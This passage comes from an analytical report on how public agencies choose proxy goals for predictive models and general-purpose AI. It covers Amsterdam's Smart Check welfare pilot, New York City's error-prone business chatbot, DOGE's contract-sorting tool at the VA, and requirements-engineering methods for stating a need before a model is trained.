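Different measures of success could explain part of this disagreement. Suppose caseworkers would have selected 100 people for investigation and the model selected 150, and that investigations would have found problems with 40 of the caseworkers' selections and 62 of the model's. The share of investigations that found nothing would have dropped slightly, from 60% to about 59%, but the number of people investigated needlessly would have risen from 60 to 88. An official who wanted to detect more unlawful applications could call this an improvement, while one who wanted fewer investigations would call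 it a failure.

That explanation is incomplete because, according to the research page, the *number* of wrongful flags fell. It is hard to see how this could happen if the city investigated more people with about the same rate of success. Lighthouse's account is more convincing on this point. Lighthouse published its code and the results it relied on, which city staff had calculated from the real data. The research page gives no figures, and it dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot had started. Lighthouse's evidence also has weaknesses, because city staff could not fully reproduce some of their earlier results and European privacy law prevented the journalists from checking individual records.

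The pilot's dates differ between sources. Lighthouse gives June to August 2023, the research page gives April to August, and the register gives April to July but also lists an end date of September. The register describes the pilot as if it were still running, so its dates may come from the original plan. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than a staff member.

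### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. An overview in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

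Amsterdam officials wanted to prevent debt and needless investigations, but they trained the model on subjective judgments about people the city had already investigated, which were not a valid target. Rotterdam had the same basic problem. Amsterdam's fairness tests, explainable model and expert reviews dealt with other risks, and none of them measured how well the "investigation-worthy" label matched the incorrect payments that lead to debt.

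The city could have created a better target by investigating a random sample of applications and recording what each investigation changed, including any payment that turned out to be too low. If 7% of applications contained a problem, a sample of 1,000 would have yielded only about 70 examples, and about 930 people would have been checked needlessly. Seventy examples might have been enough to test a model, but probably not to train one. The city would also have had to make these checks much gentler than its usual investigations to avoid causing the harm the research was meant to reduce.

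The stated aims were still useful because they gave officials a standard for judging the pilot a failure. Amsterdam had promised fewer investigations and no bias, so a rise in investigations counted as a failure, and doubt about discrimination was enough to stop the project. The same rise might have looked like success if the city had aimed only to find more incorrect applications. Rotterdam's audit office, by contrast, found that the city had no guidelines for evaluating its algorithms, and Rotterdam continued to use its model for about four years.

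The comparison does not prove that Amsterdam stopped because of its aims. A scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, had brought down the Dutch government in 2021, and Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm to his critics. A city with vaguer aims might have stopped for the same political reason. Stopping was probably easier because the pilot was small and the city had presented it as a trial. The projected savings of €2.4 million a year were not enough for the city to continue Smart Check, whereas Australian officials had continued Robodebt despite warnings that averaging was unlawful.

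After the pilot, Amsterdam returned to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied. That project would have met a different need, and its labels could not have come from the 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people who had asked for help.

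## General-purpose AI models in public services

Rotterdam and Amsterdam could not train a model until they had chosen a label for it to predict. An agency that buys access to a general-purpose model skips that step because the developer has already trained the model, first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to produce responses that people or automated graders rate highly. The agency still has to decide what to ask the model and what to do with the answers, and those decisions can introduce a proxy.

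Suppose the imaginary benefits office licenses a large language model to help with wrong payments. An employee writes a prompt, the instructions sent with each request, telling the model to flag claims that "look suspicious." To save money, the office supplies only the application form from each file. Caseworkers read only the flagged claims, so they will probably never see the claim of an underpaid household whose form looks ordinary. Managers judge the project by the number of flags a week. Although the office has not trained a model, its prompt, choice of documents, threshold for human review and success measure all now stand in for the original aim.

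Such an office should state its need before it buys or configures the model, since training is already over. Changing course should also be easier, because rewriting a prompt takes minutes, while relabeling 20,000 files could take months. But the office will rewrite the prompt only if somebody notices that it specifies the wrong task. Most of the evidence on how agencies handle this comes from journalism, which tends to cover failures, and from agencies' own reports, which tend to cover successes.

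### New York City's business chatbot

In the fall of 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 with questions about the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

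The reporters could compare the answers with the law, so this was an outside check. But they chose the questions, so their results do not give an overall error rate.

*New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the chatbot online after the errors became public. Adams said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice.

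The chatbot's errors suggest that the model was unreliable, but the city's warning to business owners not to rely on its answers is better evidence of a proxy goal. Owners needed answers they could safely act on. The city accepted a chatbot that responded to questions and left owners to check the answers, though they had come because they did not know the rules.

It is unclear whether the city started with the technology or the need. It named a group of users and a plausible problem, but The Markup's reporting does not establish whether anyone asked business owners what they found difficult, or compared a chatbot with a better search page or a telephone line. Adams later promised "the best chatbot system on the globe," which suggests some attachment to the format, though he said this after the launch.

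If the city had stated the need as "answers that owners can lawfully act on," it would have had a test to run before launch. City lawyers could have written 300 typical questions with correct answers. If the chatbot had answered all 300 correctly, the city could have been 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below about 1%. The chatbot could not state the minimum wage correctly, so it would presumably have failed quickly.

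The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the first reports of its errors. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who put its cost at around half a million dollars, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut. The Markup reported on February 4 that the city had taken it down. A member of Mamdani's transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the newsrooms' reporting, so the errors contributed to the decision, but only once the city was looking for savings.

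### Sorting contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to military veterans, said it had 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to help. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged.

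The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable," Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

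In his prompt, Lavingia told the model to spare contracts for "direct patient care" and to flag "soft services" and work that VA staff could easily do themselves, but he did not explain what a hospital needs to care for patients. The opening instructions exempted health-care IT that directly supported patient care, as reproduced in Orlando Advocate's repost of ProPublica's analysis, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The model still flagged internet service, on the grounds that it was several layers removed from clinical care.

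The VA said it wanted to make sure that each contract benefited veterans and was a good use of taxpayers' money. The tool's proxy was whether the first few pages described direct patient care. In one case, the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract and still classified the contract as munchable, because it had no evidence that the contract supported care. ProPublica found that the contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

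Some of the tool's faults came from the technology of the time. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A current model could read every contract in full and would probably make fewer such mistakes, but with the same instructions it could still treat an internet connection as dispensable.

The prompt was easy to change, and Lavingia revised it, but ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set of clarifications had probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that the tool was not aggressive enough. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contracts are dispensable, and that with the first prompt the model flags 60 of them along with 90 contracts the department needs. With a revised prompt, it flags 90 of the dispensable contracts along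 with 300 needed ones. Someone who looks only for missed savings will see an improvement, even though the share of correct flags has dropped from 40% to 23%.

The order to review contracts came first, along with a presumption in favor of cutting them. The published accounts mention a deadline but no savings target for the tool, so this is savings-first scoping only in a loose sense. The available technology then limited what the tool could read. The VA already had a better test, a questionnaire asking whether a contract provided direct care, required skills the department could not hire, or covered only administrative support. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), which summarizes a review by the VA's inspector general, tight deadlines left officials little opportunity to use the questionnaire properly.

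Lavingia gave VA employees the results, with the munchable contracts at the top, and said that no contract ended without human review. The value of such a review depends on how much time reviewers have. On February 21, before Lavingia arrived, officials had under 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions (one contract can include several), clear them with senior staff and report on them. The review of the tool's list may have been more careful, but published accounts do not describe it in detail.

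The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Officials might have canceled some of these without the tool. Two weeks before Lavingia wrote the tool, Edwards (2025) reported in *VA to Phase Out $1.8B in Non-Mission-Critical, Duplicative Contracts* that the VA had started canceling 585 contracts.

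In June 2025 two senators asked the inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, listed the use of AI among the possible subjects. The review, released in September 2026, found that the VA had terminated 435 of 2,210 contract actions, worth about $1.1 billion, and officials said the terminations had done no harm, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reported that staff had generally complied with the rules for ending contracts. Bureaucracy Times' summary does not attribute any of the terminations to the tool, so the tool's effect on veterans remains unknown.

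The review is more informative about how the VA measured success. In July 2025, the department told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found that it had terminated only 366, 17 of which it later reinstated. Most of the others had reached their normal end, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official said that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended." Some of the inflated figures came from honest mistakes by people who did not know contracting terms. Still, a department can report progress without saving any money if it counts finished orders as cuts.

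### When use becomes the goal

An agency that gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot may have no specific problem to judge it against. According to FedScoop, the VA's inspector general found that clinical staff had received general AI chat tools without proper oversight and that the department had limited ability to monitor errors. Usage is much easier to measure, because the software can count users, prompts or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

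The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial AI models. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the platform's growth over six months. This is a 1,775% increase, the figure Rogelberg (2026) uses in the headline *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. By September, the department was reporting 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

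These totals are weak evidence of how much the platform helps. The Department of War said that more than 1.6 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average fewer than three per person per week, and someone who tried the platform once counts the same in the user total as a daily user. The department also reports that staff can now draft reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200. That is closer to a measure of benefit, but it covers only staff time, not the reports' accuracy.

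The department presents these numbers as an achievement, but that does not prove that managers pressed staff to raise them. There is clearer evidence from Amazon, a private company, of what can happen when employees compete on usage. Its internal leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked employees by their activity on the company's AI coding platform. Some gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their rank, and Amazon withdrew the leaderboard because of the extra cost, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which relays a May 2026 Financial Times report. A senior executive told staff not to use AI just for the sake of it.

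Amazon said the leaderboard was not a formal measure. But Mediaweek, citing 404 Media, describes an employee who cheated after a performance review criticized them for using AI too little. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta also ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, and that companies were pulling back as costs rose faster than productivity.

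Usage can be a fair proxy for usefulness before anyone rewards it, because people tend to return to tools that help them, so *v* in the *r* × *v* model may start out reasonably high. Once a ranking or performance review depends on the usage count, employees can raise it without doing anything useful, and *v* falls even though the software still counts accurately. Low use is still informative, because a tool can't help people who don't open it. High use needs to be checked against a second measure, such as whether the benefits office's letters lead to fewer confused telephone calls.

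### Starting from a 130-day wait

The VA also had an automation project that addressed a measured problem. In a March 2025 email to DOGE, published by ProPublica, a senior official wrote that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had led to decisions on 3% of recent claims in less than 30 days. The official wanted the department to raise that share to 30% and eventually decide all but the most complex claims within a few days.

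Veterans waiting for money want a quicker decision, and the department could measure the wait with or without AI. The results are modest. If the 3% of claims would otherwise have taken the average time and now took 30 days, the average fell by three days, to 127. Deciding 30% of claims in 30 days would cut it to 100. The true gain may be smaller, because a pilot could easily have picked simple claims that staff would have decided quickly anyway.

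The email is an official's own account, written to win support for expansion, and it does not separate AI from other automation or specify whether the pilot used a general-purpose model. Speed is also a proxy, since a wrongful denial after ten days would count as a success even though the veteran might then spend months appealing it. The department would also need to track decision accuracy, ideally by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of fast and slow claims.

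### How builders of agents identify needs

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, such as searching records or sending an email, so a mistaken goal can take effect before anyone reads an answer. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers on building these systems. Only 26 dealt with requirements, the fewest for any of five stages of development, while 215 dealt with testing. Companies may study their customers' needs without publishing the work, so the count is a better measure of what researchers study than of what builders do.

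Public guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, advises developers to start with a use case, build a system that handles it, and improve that system through evaluation. Anthropic recommends first testing whether a single request to a model would be enough, so developers don't have to start with an agent. But Ge and colleagues point out that the guidance leaves open how developers should turn a task into requirements that reflect the needs of everyone involved.

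The methods vary in whom they consult. For a human resources chatbot, Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees and held a two-day workshop with five AI experts. Employees worried about unreliable answers, so the team required the chatbot to cite sources that users could check and to decline to answer when it lacked the information. The same requirements could have helped New York's business owners. With a tool called Yuma, an agent instead questions the person requesting a system about the system's goals and limits. This is quicker, but if that person is a manager who wants more contracts canceled, the questions may only produce a more detailed version of the same request.

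Other researchers specify when an agent must stop. In one design, an agent processing an employee's bonus cannot act until it has the person's name, the amount and a justification, and it asks for whatever is missing. A similar rule would have stopped the VA's tool from judging the ceiling-lift contract without any details. Ge and colleagues found much less evidence from real or sustained use than from controlled evaluations, and few methods for settling conflicts between the people affected. They also distinguish checking whether an agent follows a rule from checking whether the rule is right. For example, an agent could follow Lavingia's instructions exactly and still recommend canceling a hospital's internet service.

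## Requirements methods for settling the goal before training

Requirements engineers have methods for tracing an instruction back to its purpose and checking whether a machine that followed the instruction would achieve that purpose. The imaginary benefits office could use them before its engineers train anything on the 20,000 closed reviews.

### Goals, assumptions and obstacles

Goal modeling starts with a proposed feature and asks why anyone wants it. Suppose the office's first draft reads, "The system shall flag claims with a likely overpayment." The office wants flags so that reviewers will open those claims and correct overpayments, and it wants to correct overpayments because every household should receive the amount the law allows. An analyst puts that last answer at the top of a diagram, then works back down by asking how the office could achieve it. The office could correct wrong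 payments or prevent them. Correcting them includes finding underpayments, which the first draft left out, and preventing them might take only a clearer form or an earlier reminder. The flagging system is now one of several options the office can compare.

KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and others developed from the early 1990s, breaks goals down in this way until a single person or component can be responsible for each one. Eric Yu's i* (pronounced "i star"), a related method from the same decade, starts with the people involved and what they depend on one another for. Households depend on the office for the right payment, the office depends on households to report their wages, and a minister may depend on the office for savings. Drawing these links can expose a conflict early. For example, a review that finds an underpayment helps the household but reduces the savings.

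Both methods describe what people want, but a computer can act only on what reaches it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson therefore separated three kinds of statement, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning. Requirements, *R*, describe what people want to be true in the world. The specification, *S*, describes what the machine must do. Domain properties, *D*, are assumptions about the world that hold whether or not the machine exists. The engineers' task is to show that

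*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*,

which means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, people will get what they wanted.

For the office, *R* might be that every household receives the right amount. *S* might be that the program ranks claims by the predicted chance that a reviewer would tick the box and sends the top 2,000 to staff each month. To expect *S* to achieve *R*, the office must assume that reviewers tick the box whenever a payment is wrong, that past reviews resemble the claims nobody reviewed, and that staff have time to correct what they find. Writing these assumptions down lets somebody check them. The first is false, because reviewers never looked for underpayments. The program could therefore meet its specification perfectly while the requirement failed, and a test on held-back files would not reveal the problem because it checks only *S*. Robodebt similarly depended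 on the assumption that people earn about the same amount every fortnight.

The analyst also lists obstacles, which are conditions that would prevent a goal from being met. Suppose the goal is for households to report a change in wages within two weeks. Households might not know the rule, the form might ask for annual pay, or the reminder might arrive after the deadline, and the office can remove all three obstacles without a model.

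The office cannot use goal modeling to determine which goal belongs at the top, because managers could write "recover £5 million" there and produce an equally tidy diagram. The office should also mark the lower branches as guesses, given the evidence that designers can fixate on anything labeled a requirement.

### REAL: using failures to revise the requirements

Bennaceur and colleagues built the REAL framework (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail) around the expectation that a trained model will fail in ways its developers did not foresee. A team first asks stakeholders for their goals and builds an early version of the system. The team then repeats three steps: find situations in which the system violates a requirement, identify the obstacle each failure reveals, and make a repair.

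The researchers' example is a car's automatic braking system. A trained model detects pedestrians in camera images, and a conventional program applies the brakes. They ran the system in a driving simulator, using a search program that combined different pedestrians, movements and weather conditions to provoke failures. They set aside failures in conditions where the car was not meant to operate, such as extreme fog. In the remaining failures, the system missed children because they looked small, missed people who did not stand out from the background, or performed poorly in moderate fog.

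The researchers then compared fixes. A larger detection model was more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. Retraining the original model on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut collisions from 100% to zero in the scenarios that had previously failed in normal weather. Retraining on 50 examples of failures barely helped. They also tried keeping the model unchanged and adjusting the brakes to slow the car gently at 30% confidence and stop it fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or two in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%.

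These results show that the repairs worked in a simulator, but engineers who weren't using REAL might also have noticed that the car was hitting children and retrained the model. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare REAL with another requirements process. No stakeholders took part, so the researchers supplied the goals and judged the failures themselves. Collisions are also easy to recognize, whereas the benefits office has no simulator that would reveal underpaid households, so it would have to check households fully to find its failures.

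REAL also lets a team resolve a failure by changing the requirement or by narrowing the conditions under which the system must work. For a car, it can be sensible to state that the system does not operate in thick fog. The office could likewise state that its system covers only overpayments. Its specification would then satisfy its requirement, but the underpaid household would be no better off. The logic is equally sound in both cases, so people have to judge whether a revision clarifies the need or abandons it. Bennaceur and colleagues leave that judgment to stakeholders and engineers, and their evaluation did not test how such a group would make it.

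### Deciding whether to build at all

Teams usually use REAL after somebody has decided to build a system. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed *The Situate AI Guidebook* to address that earlier decision. They developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from American public agencies and community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven advocates.

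One developer's account shows why an agency might want to settle a model's goal before training. Leaders had asked for a model to find fraud "where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud," and the developer struggled to learn what problem they wanted to solve. The model seemed to be a "cool thing we could do." The developer realized that it would refer more cases than investigators could handle. In what may be the same case, a team tried to talk its leaders out of a fraud model because it would produce many false alarms and the investigations were highly intrusive.

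The guidebook contains 132 questions: 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about society and law, 18 about data and modeling, and 24 about how the agency would run the system. A facilitator chooses the topics and participants, and the group discusses selected questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counterarguments. The agency publishes the report and invites comments.

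One question is what problems the tool might create elsewhere if it improved its target outcome perfectly. If the benefits office had a model that found every overpayment, reviewers would spend all their time on debts, underpaid households would wait longer, and more people would appeal. None of these problems depends on the model making a mistake, so better accuracy would not solve them. Another question is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could help. The office could answer the first part with its estimates of wrong payments, but it would have no evidence for the second until it had tried the reminder.

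The guidebook lets a group go ahead with a project after recording a serious objection and describing a plan to address it. Kawakami and colleagues originally wanted everyone in the workshop to agree on a recommendation before the project moved forward, but participants thought this impractical. The researchers say they do not yet know how effective the guidebook is in practice. They approached 19 agencies and four took part, so the participants may have been unusually willing to question their own projects.

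### Tools for specifying a target

A group that decides to go ahead still has to choose a target variable. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns ideas about validity from social science into questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Some data scientists already ask such questions informally. Guerdan and colleagues found that participants looked for irrelevant factors that could affect an outcome, and chose outcomes with the planned intervention in mind. In the office's case, a tick that partly records missing paperwork would be affected by an irrelevant factor. The choice of target would also depend on what the office planned to do, since a model for choosing whom to remind needs a different target from one for choosing whom to investigate.

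Other tools let people examine a target by building a quick prototype. With the program Tempo (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025), data scientists specify whom a model makes predictions about, when it makes them, what information it uses and what it predicts. They write these choices in a query language meant to be readable by people who don't program. Tempo then trains a prototype and helps domain experts look for groups of people with unusual results.

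It also issues warnings, including one when a model with only five input variables performs at least 95% as well as the full model. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a team predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 90 days and learns that three variables, two of them about past admissions, do almost as well as the full model. The team's clinician points out that doctors would already know those patients were at risk. In the benefits office, the same warning might show that missed deadlines account for most of the model's accuracy, and a caseworker could recognize that the tick often measures late paperwork.

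Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo in three case studies, on web browsing, critical care and home health care. They report that involving experts early helped teams discover sooner that a modeling goal would not work. This is closer to evidence of better targets than a satisfaction survey would be, but case studies can't establish what the same teams would have chosen without Tempo. The office also couldn't learn from a warning based on existing columns that it has no column for underpayments.

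*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, adjusts the model's scores to suit each outcome, and measures the average prediction error. The model passes only if there is good statistical evidence that its error is lower for every acceptable outcome than for the unacceptable one. In an admissions example, the model passed when the unacceptable outcome was the applicant's gender, but not when it was race.

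Coston gives a British welfare example in which the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim, deliberate or not, as a proxy for fraud. An office that wanted to predict fraud could name honest mistakes as the unacceptable outcome, if it had recorded which inaccuracies were deliberate. The imaginary office wants to predict wrong payments, so it could name missing paperwork instead. If the model failed, Coston would have the developers reconsider the problem, though a failure could also mean that they had too little data. Even a model that passed could ignore every underpaid household if the office used the old tick as its acceptable outcome.

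### A specification for the benefits office

The office can now write its plan on one page. The figures are invented, but each entry is specific enough for someone outside the project to dispute.

| Item | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Every household receives the amount the law allows |
| Construct | Whether this month's payment is wrong, in either direction |
| Ideal target | The result of a full check of income, rent and household members, in pounds over or under |
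| Data required | Full checks of randomly chosen households, including ones nobody suspects |
| Gap from existing data | The 20,000 files cover only claims picked for review, omit underpayments and treat some missing paperwork as overpayment |
| Alternative without AI | A clearer wage form and an earlier reminder |
| Measure of success | The share of payments that are wrong, from a new random sample of full checks |
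| Stopping condition | Do not train on the old ticks if their correlation with wrong payments is below 0.5. Do not build any model if the form and reminder cut wrong payments from 10% to 7% or less |

The entry on existing data already blocks training, because nobody knows how closely the tick tracks wrong payments across all households. To find out, the office draws 1,000 claims at random. Ordinary reviewers handle each claim in the usual way, and a second team checks it in full without seeing the reviewers' answers. Suppose the results are as follows.

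| Result of the full check | Reviewer ticked "overpayment found" | Reviewer ticked "no overpayment found" |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 40 | 15 |
| Underpaid | 0 | 45 |
| Correct | 30 | 870 |

The correlation between the tick and a wrong payment is about 0.43, below the minimum of 0.5, so the office is not allowed to train on the old files. The margin of error is roughly 0.1 either way, and a manager might argue that the true figure could be above 0.5. The written rule settles this in advance by requiring the estimate itself to reach the minimum, so the project does not get the benefit of the doubt.

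The manager could also point out that the tick's correlation with *overpayment* is about 0.62, which would pass. The project could go ahead at once, with the same model and files, if the office deleted the words "in either direction" from the written construct. The dataset, rather than the need, would then determine the goal. Writing the construct down cannot prevent that edit, but it makes the edit visible, and whoever approves it must explain why 45 of the 100 wrong payments in the sample no longer count.

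If the office decides not to train on the ticks, it can still work on reducing wrong payments by trying the form and reminder on a randomly chosen half of households. Full checks of about 1,350 households in each half would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong payments from 10% to 7%. If the reminder does too little, the office can use those checks to start a better set of labels, which covers both kinds of error and includes people nobody suspected.

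Before a later model affected anyone's payments, the office would also have to decide whether to pilot it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in the governance of public space, sets out conditions that should keep a project from reaching the pilot stage: its critical limitations are undocumented, evaluation finds unacceptable errors for particular groups or places, or nobody can audit it independently. The office could adopt these conditions and add a limit on how many correct payments it suspends. It should also give the decision to someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on the project, such as its head of audit, so that the decision isn't left to the person with the most to lose from stopping.

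### Better targets or satisfied users?

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to use a requirements method and then measured whether they chose better targets than other teams. Several tested something easier, such as which design participants preferred. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) removed the sliders from its toolkit and made it less interactive because participants thought a static version would help them reflect. That is a good way to make a toolkit people will use, but their preference does not show that they would design a better system with it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) demonstrates its method on a hypothetical public-sector case and calls for trials under real limits on time, staff and money.

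*Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* (Emmerson, Ghani and Shi, 2025) compared project proposals written by language models with 21 that people had scoped under expert guidance. In a blind review, reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, thoroughness, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The human proposals averaged 3.86, and those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.58 higher. Newer models would probably write even more convincing proposals. But the reviewers rated only the written proposals, and nobody built the projects to see whether they met a need.

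The instructions also ruled out some good answers. Emmerson and colleagues told the models to propose a solution using AI and to avoid ones that were "trivial, purely analytical, or outreach initiatives," which would probably have excluded the benefits office's reminder. To help New York City reach residents with limited access to digital platforms, the model DeepSeek-V3 suggested learning about them from social media. Emmerson and colleagues noticed the contradiction. As with the office's underpayments, the people who most need help are missing from the data.

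The best evidence about the quality of proxies comes from Meta's checks of its own. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to compare a proxy with the outcome it stands for. The package first checks whether the cases with a known outcome represent the whole population. It then checks how well the proxy matches individual outcomes, whether it leads to the same overall conclusion, and whether the relationship holds in new settings. In two of six applications, the team rejected every proxy it had considered.

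One of those applications estimated how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labeled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue full of accounts that had already attracted suspicion. About 32% of the labeled accounts were scams, but the estimate fell to 3% after the researchers adjusted for how the queue differed from the platform as a whole. One proxy agreed strongly with the experts on the original sample, but after the adjustment it detected only 17% of scams, while the other two detected about 30%. Like the review queue, the benefits office's files are not a representative sample.

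In another application, Meta found a proxy that was good enough for a limited purpose. It wanted to know how product changes affected customers' failure to pay, which takes at least 60 days to measure. A model's early prediction had the right direction in 23 of 27 comparisons, so Meta used it to decide whether an effect was positive or negative, but not how large it was. (The company altered the published figures to protect confidential information, while preserving their relative sizes.)

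These checks measure the proxy directly, so they are more useful evidence than approval ratings. However, someone must have measured the real outcome for at least some cases, and the checks do not test whether that outcome, such as pounds recovered, is the right goal.

### Changing needs, lost time and unequal power

People often discover what they want only when they see a prototype. A caseworker may approve a written plan for a risk score, then realize on seeing the score that a list of missing documents would be more useful. This is a good reason not to settle every detail before training, and the developers who made do with imperfect data often learned by trying things. The office can still fix its need and its independent measure of success while leaving its target open. Engineers could build prototypes with invented households, or even train trial models on the old files, as long as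 any new target passes the same check before it affects anyone. If a prototype changes the office's understanding of the need itself, the office should rewrite the page and record why. Kawakami and colleagues' participants likewise wanted to return to the guidebook's questions throughout development.

Early specification also takes time and money. If an ordinary review costs £60 and a full check costs £150, testing the old ticks on 1,000 claims would cost £210,000. That is a lot to spend before building anything, but it is less than two months of the office's spending on reviews, which is £120,000 a month for 2,000 reviews. It is a reasonable price for learning that the training data omit almost half of the wrong payments. The same effort would be wasteful for a tool that suggests headings for internal memos.

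AI has changed this trade-off by making code easier to produce. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the better AI becomes at writing software, the more developers depend on people to specify correctly what the software should do. They warn of "specification overfitting," in which software satisfies the written specification but not the broader problem. If the office asks an AI system for a program that detects overpayments, the system may write the code, tests and documentation from that request alone. Every test could pass even if the program doesn't solve the office's problem, much as a model can score well against a bad label. The paper also describes "specification debt," a buildup of incomplete or inconsistent specifications whose faults reappear each time AI generates a new version.

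Their essay argues the case without testing it, and the evidence they cite is indirect. In one study, giving GPT-4 a whole paragraph instead of an isolated sentence raised its accuracy on a regulatory task from about 41% to 81%. This shows that context helped an older model, but it doesn't show that better models need better specifications. A more capable model might notice that the office had forgotten underpayments and ask about them.

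A weaker version of the argument is more convincing: AI makes specification a larger share of the work without making it harder. If a project once took 20 days to specify and 80 days to program, and AI cuts the programming to eight days, specification goes from 20% of the work to about 71%. Slow programming also gave people time to raise objections. An office that can get a working system quickly may never hold the meeting where a caseworker would have mentioned underpayments, though the time saved would more than cover that meeting. A capable model could help prepare for the meeting by listing assumptions and obstacles, but it has no authority to decide whether underpaid households matter as much as the savings target.

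The people with the most power usually make that decision. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that AI ethics toolkits mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they call for wider participation. The Situate AI Guidebook involves more of an agency's staff, but its current version is not designed for direct discussions with the public. One community advocate complained of giving feedback after a tool had been built. A social worker said colleagues might find it daunting to raise concerns in front of managers, and suggested that frontline staff meet separately and submit them in writing.

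The benefits office could do this, pay claimants to help write the need and the stopping condition, and publish both. These steps would make it harder for managers to change the goal quietly, but they would not have stopped Amsterdam from piloting Smart Check. The city's council of benefit recipients had objected in writing more than a year before the live pilot. Managers who care only about recovering money can fill in every row of the specification honestly, writing "overpayments" instead of "wrong payments," and still build the model unless someone with authority over them can refuse it.

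## Rules that require a stated need before a system is built

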